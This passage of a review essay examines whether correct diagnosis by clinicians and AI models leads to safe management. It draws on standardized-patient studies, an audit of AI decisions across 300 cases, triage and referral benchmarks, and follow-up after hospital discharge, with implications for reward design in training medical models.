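This is the strongest evidence here that knowing the diagnosis improves management. The second actor also portrayed a longer illness, which might explain a little of the difference, but probably not a rise in correct management from 13% to 62%. Satyanarayana and colleagues attribute almost all of the fall in antibiotic and steroid use to the extra referrals. Pharmacy staff who recognised tuberculosis referred the patient elsewhere, and those who referred patients supplied fewer drugs. Even so, 38% of visits with a confirmed diagnosis ended in incorrect management.

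The result was more mixed when the correct response was more complicated than simply referring the patient. In an experiment within their study, Kwan and colleagues sent actors to qualified doctors in Mumbai to describe a cough that had returned after incomplete treatment for tuberculosis. That history suggests bacteria resistant to the usual drugs, so the doctor should test for resistance or refer the patient. The researchers randomly chose which actors would carry a positive tuberculosis report. Doctors managed the case correctly in 48% of visits with the report and 29% without it, although with only 101 visits this difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 2.22, confidence interval 0.98 to 5.02).

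The report also increased one kind of mistake. Doctors prescribed the standard tuberculosis drugs, which could make resistance worse, in 18% of visits with the report and 2% without it. The confidence interval for this increase is very wide, but an increase is plausible because "tuberculosis" was a correct diagnosis and the standard drugs are the right treatment for most people who have it. These patients also needed a doctor to ask about their earlier treatment, which doctors did in detail in only 38% of visits with a report.

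### The know-do gap

The know-do gap is the difference between what clinicians say they would do and what they do. Researchers measure it by testing the same clinicians with a vignette and with a visit from an actor who describes the same illness. In Bihar, 72% of practitioners said in the diarrhoea vignette that they would offer rehydration salts, but only 17% offered them to the actor. The share choosing potentially harmful drugs without the salts rose from 21% in the vignette to 72% with the actor.

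Better-trained clinicians also do worse with actors than in vignettes. In the study by Sylvia and colleagues, village and township doctors managed 81% of tuberculosis vignettes correctly, 45 percentage points more than with the actors. They also prescribed antibiotics less often in the vignettes. Daniels, Kwan and colleagues (2019) report in *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* that practitioners in Delhi ordered tests 62 percentage points more often in vignettes than with actors.

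The vignettes show that the clinicians knew what to do, so lack of knowledge can't explain these differences. Sylvia and colleagues suggest that some doctors prefer to wait and see, since most people with a cough don't have tuberculosis, and that others earn money from the drugs they sell. They doubt overwork is the cause, because on average only about one patient was waiting when the actor arrived at a township health centre, and fewer were waiting at village clinics.

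Most medical training questions for AI are written cases, so they resemble vignettes. A reward based on written answers scores a model's stated plan rather than its actions, even when the answer includes a full treatment plan. In these studies, doctors' written answers greatly overstated the quality of the care they gave. A model doesn't profit from selling drugs, so the human causes of this gap may not apply to it, and the studies can't show whether models have a similar gap. Testing this would require comparing a model's written plans with the orders it places when it handles a similar patient step by step.

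The accuracy of a written answer can also depend on who writes it. At the end of the diarrhoea vignette, interviewers in Bihar asked practitioners whether they had prescribed antibiotics, and 36 who had prescribed them said no. A judge that read only the practitioners' own summaries would have missed this treatment error.

### Plans that ignore the patient's circumstances

Some treatment plans suit the disease but not the patient. *A qualitative evaluation of the crucial attributes of contextual Information* defines a contextual error as a wrong decision caused by a clinician's inattention to the patient's circumstances. It draws on work by Weiner and colleagues, who distinguish skill in classifying a patient's condition from skill in fitting care to the patient's life. For example, a diabetic patient's blood sugar might rise because the relative who looks after them has fallen ill. A doctor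 who doesn't ask why it rose may correctly identify poorly controlled diabetes and increase the insulin, when the patient mainly needs help at home.

Researchers can use actors to test for this by writing the circumstance into the script, along with a clue that an attentive doctor would follow up. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care* describes 400 such visits to internists (specialists in adult medicine). Those who overlooked the clues were more likely to order unnecessary tests and treatments, and the median excess cost was $231 per visit. These doctors were fully qualified, so better medical training alone probably wouldn't prevent such errors.

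Clinics can measure the same thing with real patients. *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* describes how the US Department of Veterans Affairs began tracking two percentages at two sites in 2013. Reviewers used audio recordings to count how often doctors asked about a clue when there was one, and how often the care plan took account of the patient's circumstances.

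### How far the results apply elsewhere

In these studies, diagnosis and treatment were only loosely linked. Knowing the disease helped most when it pointed to one simple action, as at the pharmacies, and much less when good care also meant avoiding unnecessary drugs or asking about the patient's history.

Better-trained clinicians may follow a correct diagnosis with the right treatment more often, though far from always. A medical language model's knowledge is closer to theirs than to an untrained village practitioner's. Kwan and colleagues found that qualified doctors managed 54% of visits correctly, compared with 19% for other practitioners, but were also more likely to prescribe unnecessary antibiotics. *Providers' knowledge of diagnosis and treatment of tuberculosis using vignettes*, another study in Bihar, found that 94% of qualified doctors' diagnoses were right, but only 55% of their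 treatments were. If nearly all of these doctors gave both a diagnosis and a treatment, at least about 40% of the correct diagnoses came with the wrong treatment.

The choice of illnesses also limits the comparison. The researchers chose common conditions that an actor could describe convincingly, and diarrhoea could almost be diagnosed from the complaint alone. Case challenges usually involve rare diseases that are hard to identify, and a doctor who identifies one may have learned much more about how to treat it. Diagnosis-only rewards might therefore improve treatment more for rare diseases than for the common ones in these studies, but most clinic patients have common illnesses.

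## An audit of AI decisions across 300 patient cases

The studies with actors showed that clinicians often name an illness correctly and then treat it wrongly. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, looked for the same pattern in AI systems. They gave the systems each patient's record a piece at a time, asked for a decision at each point, and had clinicians rate how dangerous the decisions could have been.

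### Replaying a patient's stay

The researchers divided each record into checkpoints. At each one, a system receives the evidence available by then and its own earlier decisions, then lists possible diagnoses and recommends tests, treatments and a disposition. At the last checkpoint it also gives a final diagnosis. The real doctors' assessments and plans stay hidden so the system can't copy them.

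The 300 cases came from three sources. The main one was a cardiology department in China. The second was MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from an American hospital. The third was a set of American medical exam questions that *ASCENT* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had split into stages. One example begins with a 29-year-old woman who has extreme fatigue and joint pain, which suggest an autoimmune disease. Blood tests then point to antiphospholipid syndrome, a disorder that causes clots and miscarriages.

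| Source | Cases | Average checkpoints per case | AI systems tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 96 cardiology admissions | 4.8 | 7 |
| MIMIC-IV | 96 emergency admissions to cardiology | 5.8 | 4 |
| ASCENT | 108 teaching cases from several specialties | 2.7 | 4 |

Most of the hospital patients were not critically ill. Half of the Chinese group had chronic or unspecified coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. The MIMIC-IV sample had a similar mix of diagnoses and left out anyone who died or needed intensive care.

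The strongest system was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) presented in July as its new flagship. The others were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-3-27B, MedGemma-27B (a medical model with the same base as Gemma), HuatuoGPT-o1-7B (a small medical model) and two teams of AI agents. In each team, three simulated specialists proposed a decision, a critic looked for errors and a lead physician made the final decision. One team ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and the other on Gemma. The MIMIC-IV terms of use prohibit sending patient text to public AI services, so for those records the researchers tested only the four systems they could run on their own machines. They used the same four for the ASCENT cases.

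The recorded results are fixed, so the result of a scan that the real doctors ordered still appears at a later checkpoint even if the system didn't order it. A system can therefore reach the right diagnosis using the real doctors' workup, even if its own was poor.

### Scoring each decision

Raters gave each decision separate scores for clinical validity and potential harm:

| Score | Clinical validity | Potential harm |
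|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unacceptable | None |
| 1 | Not ideal, but defensible | Mild, such as an unnecessary low-risk test |
| 2 | Acceptable | Moderate, such as a delay that could let the patient deteriorate |
| 3 | (not used) | Severe: a credible risk of death, permanent disability or irreversible organ injury |

Chen and colleagues call a decision potentially unsafe if its harm score is 2 or 3. Ratings on the two scales can differ, because an unjustified decision may be harmless and a defensible one may still carry a serious risk.

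A decision usually has several parts, such as two tests, a drug and a plan to keep the patient in hospital. Raters base each score on the worst part. They count an omission as an error only if the patient needed the missing step before the next decision or the system explicitly declined to do it. This keeps them from counting the same omission repeatedly.

Physicians also wrote a rubric for each disease. For chronic coronary artery disease, they suggested a harm score of 2 or 3 for failing to investigate a possible acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or unstable angina) despite warning signs.

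A hypothetical man arrives with chest pain at rest. The system suspects coronary artery disease and books an ultrasound of his heart for the next day, but it doesn't order an ECG or a blood test for heart damage. Raters would probably call this decision unacceptable and potentially unsafe. The real doctors ordered both tests, so normal results appear at the next checkpoint, and the system correctly concludes that he has chronic coronary artery disease. A reward based only on the final diagnosis would be 1. The omission made no difference for this man, but nobody could have known that when he arrived.

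### How clinicians corrected the AI judge

The systems produced 1,289 complete trajectories. An LLM judge, Qwen3.8-27B, scored all of them, and clinicians then rescored a sample of 300, which contained 1,372 decisions. The sample size matches the number of patients by coincidence, as clinicians did not rescore one trajectory per patient.

Three annotators, from a group of 10 people with clinical backgrounds, scored each decision independently. They saw only the evidence available at that checkpoint and the patient's documented final diagnosis. The official score was the median of the three. If their scores were two or more levels apart, or if one of them disputed a critical treatment, discharge or emergency action, a senior physician decided without seeing the judge's score. This happened for 23% of decisions. The senior physicians also reviewed a random 10% of the remaining decisions, and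 in only 2% of those did they change whether the decision counted as unacceptable or potentially unsafe.

The researchers deliberately sampled more of the trajectories that the judge had flagged, then used weights to undo the imbalance. Let E be 1 if the final diagnosis was acceptable and 0 otherwise, and let U be 1 if the trajectory contained a potentially unsafe decision before the final checkpoint. Each sampled trajectory has a weight w, the number of trajectories it represents. The rate is then

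share of acceptable diagnoses reached by an unsafe route = sum of (w × E × U) / sum of (w × E).

Suppose 100 trajectories all end with the right diagnosis, and the judge flags 80 as unsafe and clears 20. Clinicians read 20 of the flagged trajectories and find 12 unsafe. They also read four of the cleared ones and find one unsafe. Each flagged trajectory they read represents four, and each cleared one represents five, so the corrected unsafe rate is (12 × 4 + 1 × 5) / 100, or 53%, instead of the judge's 80%.

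The correction in the real data was about as large. The judge's estimate alone was 77.0% for the five single models at the Chinese hospital. The clinicians' estimate, which also covers the two agent teams, was 55.2%.

### Right diagnoses by unsafe routes

The clinician-corrected results, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Source | Acceptable diagnoses with a potentially unsafe decision on the way | Acceptable diagnoses with an unacceptable decision on the way |
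|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% (42.9 to 66.9) | 24.8% (16.3 to 36.5) |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% (59.5 to 87.5) | 51.0% (34.9 to 66.9) |
| ASCENT | 39.6% (25.8 to 55.3) | 24.3% (18.5 to 32.0) |

The intervals are wide, but even their lowest value for potentially unsafe decisions is about one in four. Severe potential harm was less common, at 11.3% of the Chinese hospital trajectories with an acceptable diagnosis.

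At that hospital, 78.6% of all trajectories ended with an acceptable diagnosis. A diagnosis-only reward would have given full marks to about 79 of every 100 trajectories, and about 43 of those 79 included a potentially unsafe decision.

The judge's scores give little reason to think that rewarding correct diagnoses would indirectly favour safe care, because potentially unsafe decisions were almost as common in trajectories with the right diagnosis as in trajectories overall. The judge found at least one such decision in 44.8% of all GPT-5.6 Sol's trajectories at the hospital, and in 43.3% of those with the right diagnosis. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 74.0% and 73.0%. Each system handled each case only once, so this is only a rough guide to what would happen with GRPO.

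These cases were also easier to diagnose than case challenges. In 79 of the 96 Chinese records, the admission note included the referring clinic's diagnosis. By the judge's count, the systems' working diagnosis already matched the final one in 87.4% of decisions before the last checkpoint. A poor workup might lead to the wrong diagnosis more often when the disease is rare and hard to identify, and a diagnosis-only reward would then discourage such workups.

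### Differences between the systems

GPT-5.6 Sol did best. After correction using the clinicians' ratings, it reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of hospital trajectories, but 35.2% of those included a potentially unsafe decision. So about 59% of its hospital trajectories reached an acceptable diagnosis without a potentially unsafe decision. The clinicians' sample did not guarantee enough trajectories from each system for a separate estimate, so these figures assume that, among trajectories the judge labeled the same way, the clinicians' ratings don't depend on which system made the decisions.

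The judge's uncorrected figures for the hospital cases allow a fuller comparison, although they overstate the danger:

| System | Acceptable final diagnosis | Share of those with a potentially unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.8% | 43.3% |
| Agent team on GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.2% | 51.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.4% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| MedGemma-27B | 76.0% | 90.4% |
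| Agent team on Gemma | 74.5% | 85.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 54.7% | 100% |

Gemma-3-27B did better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on diagnosis but worse on safety, both before and after the clinicians' correction. A hospital choosing between them by diagnostic accuracy would pick the less safe model. The difference in diagnosis is small enough to be due to chance, but the difference in safety is probably real.

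In the judge's figures, three other pairs also rank differently on diagnosis and safety. On diagnosis, Gemma ranks above MedGemma, which ranks above the Gemma agent team, and on safety this order is reversed. All three differences in safety are small, and the agent teams handled only half of the cases, so these reversals are weak evidence. Overall, the two rankings are similar, with GPT-5.6 Sol first and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B last in both, so diagnostic accuracy gives some indication of safety when the systems differ greatly in ability.

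### What the systems got wrong

The systems' most common failure in the hospital cases was omitting a time-critical action, which made up 42.0% of the failures that clinicians identified. Premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before the evidence justifies it, made up 15.0%.

The share of decisions that clinicians rated potentially unsafe also rose during the stay, from 23.0% at admission to 29.0% at the last checkpoint before discharge. Treatments accounted for 21.0% of the potentially unsafe ratings, and dispositions, such as sending a patient home too early, accounted for 17.0%.

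The audit found much less evidence of excessive testing. In the judge's count for the hospital cases, unnecessary tests made up 11.5% of failures, compared with 43.5% for critical omissions. When the researchers ignored errors that consisted only of unnecessary tests, no system's rate of unacceptable decisions changed. But the harm scale gives an unnecessary low-risk test a score of only 1, so a system could order many of them without making a potentially unsafe decision. These systems' dangerous mistakes were more often omissions than extra tests, but the results don't establish whether the systems ordered the right number of tests.

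### Seeing the whole record at once

Chen and colleagues also ran the hospital cases like written puzzles, giving each system all the test results from the whole stay at every checkpoint but still asking what it would do at that moment. The comparison relies on the judge alone and covers the five single models.

| | Evidence in stages | Whole record |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable final diagnosis | 77.4% | 77.8% |
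| At least one unacceptable decision | 55.3% | 88.7% |
| At least one potentially unsafe decision | 80.4% | 89.4% |

The diagnoses were equally good, but the decisions were much worse. In 51.2% of decisions before the last checkpoint, the systems explicitly relied on results that did not exist yet. At admission, Gemma ordered 0.67 fewer immediate tests and 0.53 more treatments per patient than it did with staged evidence. This makes sense when the test results are already available, but a doctor at the bedside doesn't have them yet.

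The judge was too harsh about harm, but it applied the same standard to both versions, so the comparison is more reliable than the percentages. The comparison suggests that a model trained on finished cases could learn to act as if the results were already available, and rewarding the diagnosis would not discourage this.

### Correcting an error

In a second experiment, the researchers stopped trajectories at their first serious error, tried different kinds of feedback, and followed each system for two more checkpoints. Clinicians rated 150 of these errors. With no feedback, 24.0% of the errors were no longer present at the next checkpoint. This rose to 24.8% when the system was told only that its decision was not accepted and that it should reconsider, and to 73.6% when an AI-written correction explained the problem and what to do instead.

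However, a new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem followed 30.2% of detailed corrections, compared with 19.7% of bare rejections. The confidence interval for this difference of 10.5 percentage points is 1.9 to 19.1, so the true difference could be quite small. Clinicians judged that only 9.0% of the corrections themselves introduced a risk. One possible explanation is that the systems kept following advice after new results had made it out of date. Among the new problems, claims that the current evidence did not support were more common after a detailed correction (21.0%) than after a rejection (13.0%). Overall, 39.6% of errors that received a detailed correction were fixed with no new potentially unsafe problem.

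### Potential harm and disagreement about it

No patient received care based on these decisions. A harm score of 2 means that a clinician saw a credible way for the patient to come to significant harm, though in most cases that harm might never happen. The 55.2% therefore doesn't measure how many patients would have been worse off, and Chen and colleagues warn against treating their figures as rates of patient harm.

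Clinicians also disagreed about which decisions were dangerous. In a pilot study, all 10 annotators rated the same 50 errors. Their agreement on whether an error was potentially unsafe had a kappa of 0.16, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.04 for whether the decision was unacceptable. In the main study, the three annotators agreed much more on the final diagnosis (0.63 on a similar scale) than on harm (0.23), which helps to explain why trainers prefer to reward the diagnosis.

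The judge did not agree well with the clinicians either. For potentially unsafe decisions, kappa was 0.21. The judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe and the clinicians 23.5%. If the two had rated independently, they would have agreed on half of the decisions:

chance agreement = 0.5 × 0.235 + 0.5 × 0.765 = 0.5.

Since kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), actual agreement was about 0.5 + 0.21 × 0.5, or 60%. This implies that the clinicians agreed with only about a third of the judge's potentially unsafe ratings. A training reward based on this judge would penalise roughly two safe decisions for every unsafe one, and a model might learn the judge's mistakes along with good practice. Other tests of LLM judges have had different results, but this judge would need a lot of correction before it was used in training.

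Disagreement makes the clinicians' figures less certain too, although using three annotators and a senior physician reduces the effect of any one person's opinion. Knowing the final diagnosis may also have influenced the annotators, because a warning sign can seem more obvious to someone who knows what it meant.

### One unsafe decision is enough

A single potentially unsafe decision marks a whole trajectory as unsafe, so the rate rises with the number of decisions. If each decision has a probability p of being potentially unsafe, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one in n decisions is

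1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With four decisions, a 10% risk per decision would make 34% of trajectories unsafe, and a 25% risk would make 68% unsafe.

This matters for comparing the three sources, because the MIMIC-IV cases had about 4.8 decisions before the final checkpoint, the Chinese cases 3.8 and the ASCENT cases 1.7. Three of the single models handled all three sources, and their rates of unsafe routes were 76.2% on the MIMIC-IV cases, 63.6% on the Chinese cases and 39.6% on the ASCENT cases. Solving the formula for p gives roughly 26%, 24% and 26% per decision. The assumption of independence is crude, but the rates may differ between sources mostly because of the number of decisions.

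Chen and colleagues checked the effect of long stays by counting only the first two decisions in the hospital cases. Of the trajectories with an acceptable diagnosis, 40.5% already included a potentially unsafe decision by that point. So the problem doesn't depend on long stays, but "about one decision in four" is a better description of these systems' error rate than "more than half of trajectories".

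### Comparisons the audit did not make

No doctors took part for comparison, and nobody scored the real doctors' decisions in the records on the same scales. Doctors make many errors too, as the visits by actors showed, and strict raters might find a potentially unsafe decision in a large share of ordinary hospital stays. The audit is good evidence that a right diagnosis doesn't guarantee safe decisions, but it can't show whether the systems were more dangerous than doctors.

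The researchers also didn't train any of the systems, so the results can't show that diagnosis-only rewards cause unsafe decisions. The system trained most nearly this way was HuatuoGPT-o1-7B. Its developers, Chen and colleagues (a different team), used about half of their exam questions to teach their models by example and rewarded correct final answers on the rest. It had the worst safety record in the hospital cases. It had probably seen the ASCENT questions in training, because Choi and colleagues kept only those that appeared in its training data. Even so, the judge found a potentially unsafe decision in 93.3% of the ASCENT trajectories where its diagnosis was right.

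That is weak evidence that the reward made HuatuoGPT-o1-7B less safe. The model was much smaller than the other single models whose names give their sizes, and it was the worst at diagnosing the hospital patients, so its unsafe decisions may reflect limited ability instead. The audit also did not include the model that HuatuoGPT-o1-7B was built from, which might have been just as unsafe.

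## Deciding where a patient should go and who follows up

In the audit, potentially unsafe decisions became more common as discharge approached and the systems had to judge whether a patient could go home. That judgement depends on how ill the patient is as well as which disease they have. A patient whose asthma settles after a puff of an inhaler can stay at home, but one whose asthma stops them clearing carbon dioxide from the blood needs an emergency department. A diagnosis-only reward is the same in both cases, because the correct answer to each is "asthma".

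A safe choice is often possible without a diagnosis. Nurses who answer medical phone lines pick a guideline for the caller's main complaint and work through its questions in order, and the first "yes" determines where the caller should go. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a system in which a language model follows the same guidelines. The system chose correctly in 98% of 50 scenarios, compared with 94.4% for a panel of five nurses.

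*Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested models that assign a probability to each level of urgency. The best model used only a user's demographic details, main complaint, risk factors and answers about warning signs. It ranked a random emergency above a random non-emergency about 87% of the time. With a 5% error margin, it could decide for about half of users whether they had an emergency, and the rest needed a longer assessment.

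### Naming a condition and choosing the level of care

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured both skills on the same cases. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

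| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

On their own, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the correct level of care 56.3% of the time, on average. The scoring exaggerates this gap because an answer needed only one condition from the doctors' combined list but had to match their level of care exactly. For example, a routine appointment counted as wrong if the doctors had chosen an urgent one. The ranking of the models is more informative, because Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions and the worst at choosing the level of care.

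People using the models chose the level of care about as well as the control group but were worse at naming conditions. The models' replies included a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but people often left it out of their final answers. People also left out symptoms, and in 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got advice to seek emergency care.

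When Bean and colleagues replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient, 57.3% of the choices of care were right. The simulated patients' scores in each scenario only weakly predicted how real people had done, which is a problem for anyone who trains a medical model on simulated patients.

The experiment took place in late 2024 with models that are now old, so its percentages don't describe current systems. Some other evidence is more favourable. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which an AI symptom checker made patients less uncertain and led them to use health services more appropriately.

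### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested it on 60 written cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and collected 960 responses. In each response, the chatbot had to choose one of four options: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

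In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It recommended too much care in 65% of responses for patients who could have stayed at home, but sent none of them to an emergency department.

The 64 emergency responses came from only four written cases, covering severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, meningitis, a torn aorta and severe allergic reactions, ChatGPT Health missed no emergencies. The 52% error rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general.

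The errors still show that a correct diagnosis can be followed by the wrong decision about where to send the patient. ChatGPT Health recognised "mild" ketoacidosis but recommended care outside hospital, although the condition is always an emergency. It also recognised the asthma attack and noted that the patient's raised carbon dioxide was an early warning sign, but gave reasons not to treat the attack as an emergency.

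An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said users can normally answer follow-up questions.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They left out the variations in race, sex and the other factors, and changed the format instead. The results for the four emergency cases were:

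| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A letter, an explanation and a confidence score | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | A single letter | 20.8% |

In the rewritten cases, every free-text answer counted as a miss was only one urgency level too low. The model typically told the patient to see someone the same day, and to go straight to the emergency department if, for example, a home test showed high ketones. Two LLM judges had to assign this advice to one of the four levels, and chose "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers considered most of them safe and disagreed that the asthma case had to be an emergency.

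These results suggest that even though disposition has only a few possible answers, a trainer rewarding it would have to decide how to score conditional advice, and that this choice could change the error rate by a factor of two or three.

### Tests of more recent models

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on cases where the patient reveals more each round. The right response at each round was to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment or recommend urgent care. The models received a short instruction to be brief, safe and clear about what to do.

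GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 9.8% of the rounds that called for it. It also sent patients to a professional in 56.9% of the rounds where they needed only self-care or where it should have asked a question first. Google's Gemini Pro made the opposite mistake, failing to recommend professional care in 63.7% of the rounds that needed it. When the right response was to ask for more information, the models did so only 33.5% of the time. On the public test cases, their average accuracy was 58.4% over all rounds but 73.9% at the last round, when they had all the information. GPT-5.5 drafted the cases and their labels, and a doctoral student and a medical trainee checked them, so some of the labels may be debatable.

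Studies of particular specialties also found that chatbots missed emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses to questions about breathing problems, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots undertriaged 23 emergencies and stated high confidence every time, so a user could not have spotted the errors from the stated confidence.

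Older models tended to recommend too much care. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, found that most of the five models they tested recommended unnecessary visits and tests more often than doctors did. GPT-4o was about as accurate as the doctors on the original cases, but its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when the patient's message was more emotional or colloquial.

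### Treat or refer

*GPAgentBench-2K* scores diagnosis, treatment and disposition separately. Its 2,428 cases come from real visits to general practitioners, and two senior physicians checked each one. The agent can question a simulated patient, examine them and order tests. It must then either diagnose and treat the patient itself or refer them to a specialist, which ends the case. "Management accuracy" measures only whether the agent chose correctly between treating and referring.

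| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment | Management accuracy | Missed referrals | Unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.0% | 46.0% | 55.9% | 67.2% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.8% | 41.6% | 55.9% | 47.8% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.1% | 53.2% | 56.3% | 51.2% | 38.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.7% | 36.0% | 60.2% | 77.1% | 13.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56.7% | 49.2% | 41.2% | 40.3% | 71.8% |
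| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | 62.3% | 33.2% | 48.5% | 39.3% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | 25.4% | 46.4% | 54.7% | 52.8% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 48.9% | 23.4% | 20.6% | 77.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 18.4% | 47.4% | 89.6% | 21.1% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at diagnosis but missed two-thirds of the necessary referrals. Of the 485 test patients, 284 needed treatment by the general practitioner, so an agent that never referred anyone would have a management accuracy of 58.6%. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better, by a margin that could be due to chance. The referral decisions partly reflect local custom, so an agent might score differently under another health system's rules.

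Unlike the audit, this benchmark includes Qwen2.5-7B, the model HuatuoGPT-o1-7B was built from. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B scored higher than Qwen2.5-7B on diagnosis and treatment, but its management accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 47.4%. It probably often ran out of turns before making a decision, which is a simpler explanation for the gap than harm from rewarding correct answers. It used 8.6 of its 10 permitted turns on average. It also failed on about 80% of patients in each group, which would be strange for an agent that always finished by treating or referring. The larger HuatuoGPT-o1-72B missed fewer referrals than Qwen2.5-72B and made somewhat more unnecessary ones.

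The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B in their simulated clinic. With ordinary GRPO, they combined accuracy and safety in a single score, which allows a correct diagnosis to make up for an unsafe decision. They compared this with a constrained version, which in outline uses

combined advantage = reward advantage − λ × cost advantage

The constrained version of GRPO uses a cost that includes wrong referral decisions, and it raises the cost's weight, λ, while the cost stays above a set limit. Expensive testing has a separate cost and weight. Ordinary GRPO reduced missed referrals from 89.6% to 83.6%. The constrained version reduced them to 82.1%, which is about three fewer patients than with ordinary GRPO. Unnecessary referrals rose to 28.5% with ordinary GRPO and 26.1% with the constrained version.

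One test patient had blood in the stool, and both the untrained model and the constrained model found an irregular mass in the rectum. The untrained model diagnosed rectal cancer and treated it in general practice. The constrained model referred the patient at once. If cancer was the confirmed diagnosis, a diagnosis-only reward would give the untrained model 1 and the constrained model 0, because the referral ended the case before the constrained model named a disease. Training on that reward would discourage referral. A trainer could avoid this by asking for a suspected diagnosis with each referral, but the reward would then be 1 whether the model referred this patient or treated the cancer in general practice.

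### After the patient leaves

Even a good decision about where to send a patient can fail if nobody follows up. *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* describes a newborn whose doctors diagnosed retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease, and referred the baby to a local specialist. That specialist was no longer available, the next appointment was a month away, and the child was blind by then. The mother said nobody had told her that the timing mattered. In another case, a woman had breathlessness and a blood test that suggested a clot. A doctor told her to go to the emergency department, but she went home and died of a pulmonary embolism.

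Hospitals also send patients home before all their test results have arrived. *Discharging Patients With Pending Microbiology Cultures* cites a 2005 study by Roy and colleagues, which found that 41% of patients left with at least one result pending and that 9.4% of the pending results might require action. Doctors were unaware of 61.6% of those that might. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* adds that 37.1% of the results doctors missed called for a change in diagnosis or treatment, and 12.6% called for urgent action. At these rates, for every 1,000 pending results, doctors would miss about 21 that should change a patient's care, including about 7 urgent ones.

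More recent reports suggest the problem persists. *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* describes a child who reported pain when urinating the night before going home. A doctor ordered a urine culture, but the team that discharged the child didn't know about it. The culture grew bacteria, nobody acted on the result, and the child came back days later with an infection severe enough to need intensive care. Staff at that hospital took 8.4 days on average to mark a result as dealt with, and departmental averages ranged from 0.4 to 44 days. The same paper cites a review in which hospitals failed to follow up 20% to 61% of test results after discharge.

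This part of care is also difficult for language models. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), they averaged 57.3% for discharge planning, compared with 67.1% for medication safety and 68.1% for judging a patient's response to treatment.

A case that ends when the model names the disease can't score where the patient goes or who follows up, because culture results, missed appointments and the patient's decision to go home all come later. To reward follow-up, a trainer would have to continue the simulation after discharge, deliver the late result and record whether the model contacted the family or made sure that a particular doctor would. The trainer would also need a rule for who was responsible. *Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures* describes a review of medical imaging which found that even hospitals have difficulty deciding this.

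## Studies in which AI models managed patients well

In the audit and the triage tests, models often made poor decisions after a correct diagnosis, but in other studies they have managed patients about as well as doctors, or better. If models can learn to manage patients without being rewarded for it, leaving management out of the reward may do little harm.

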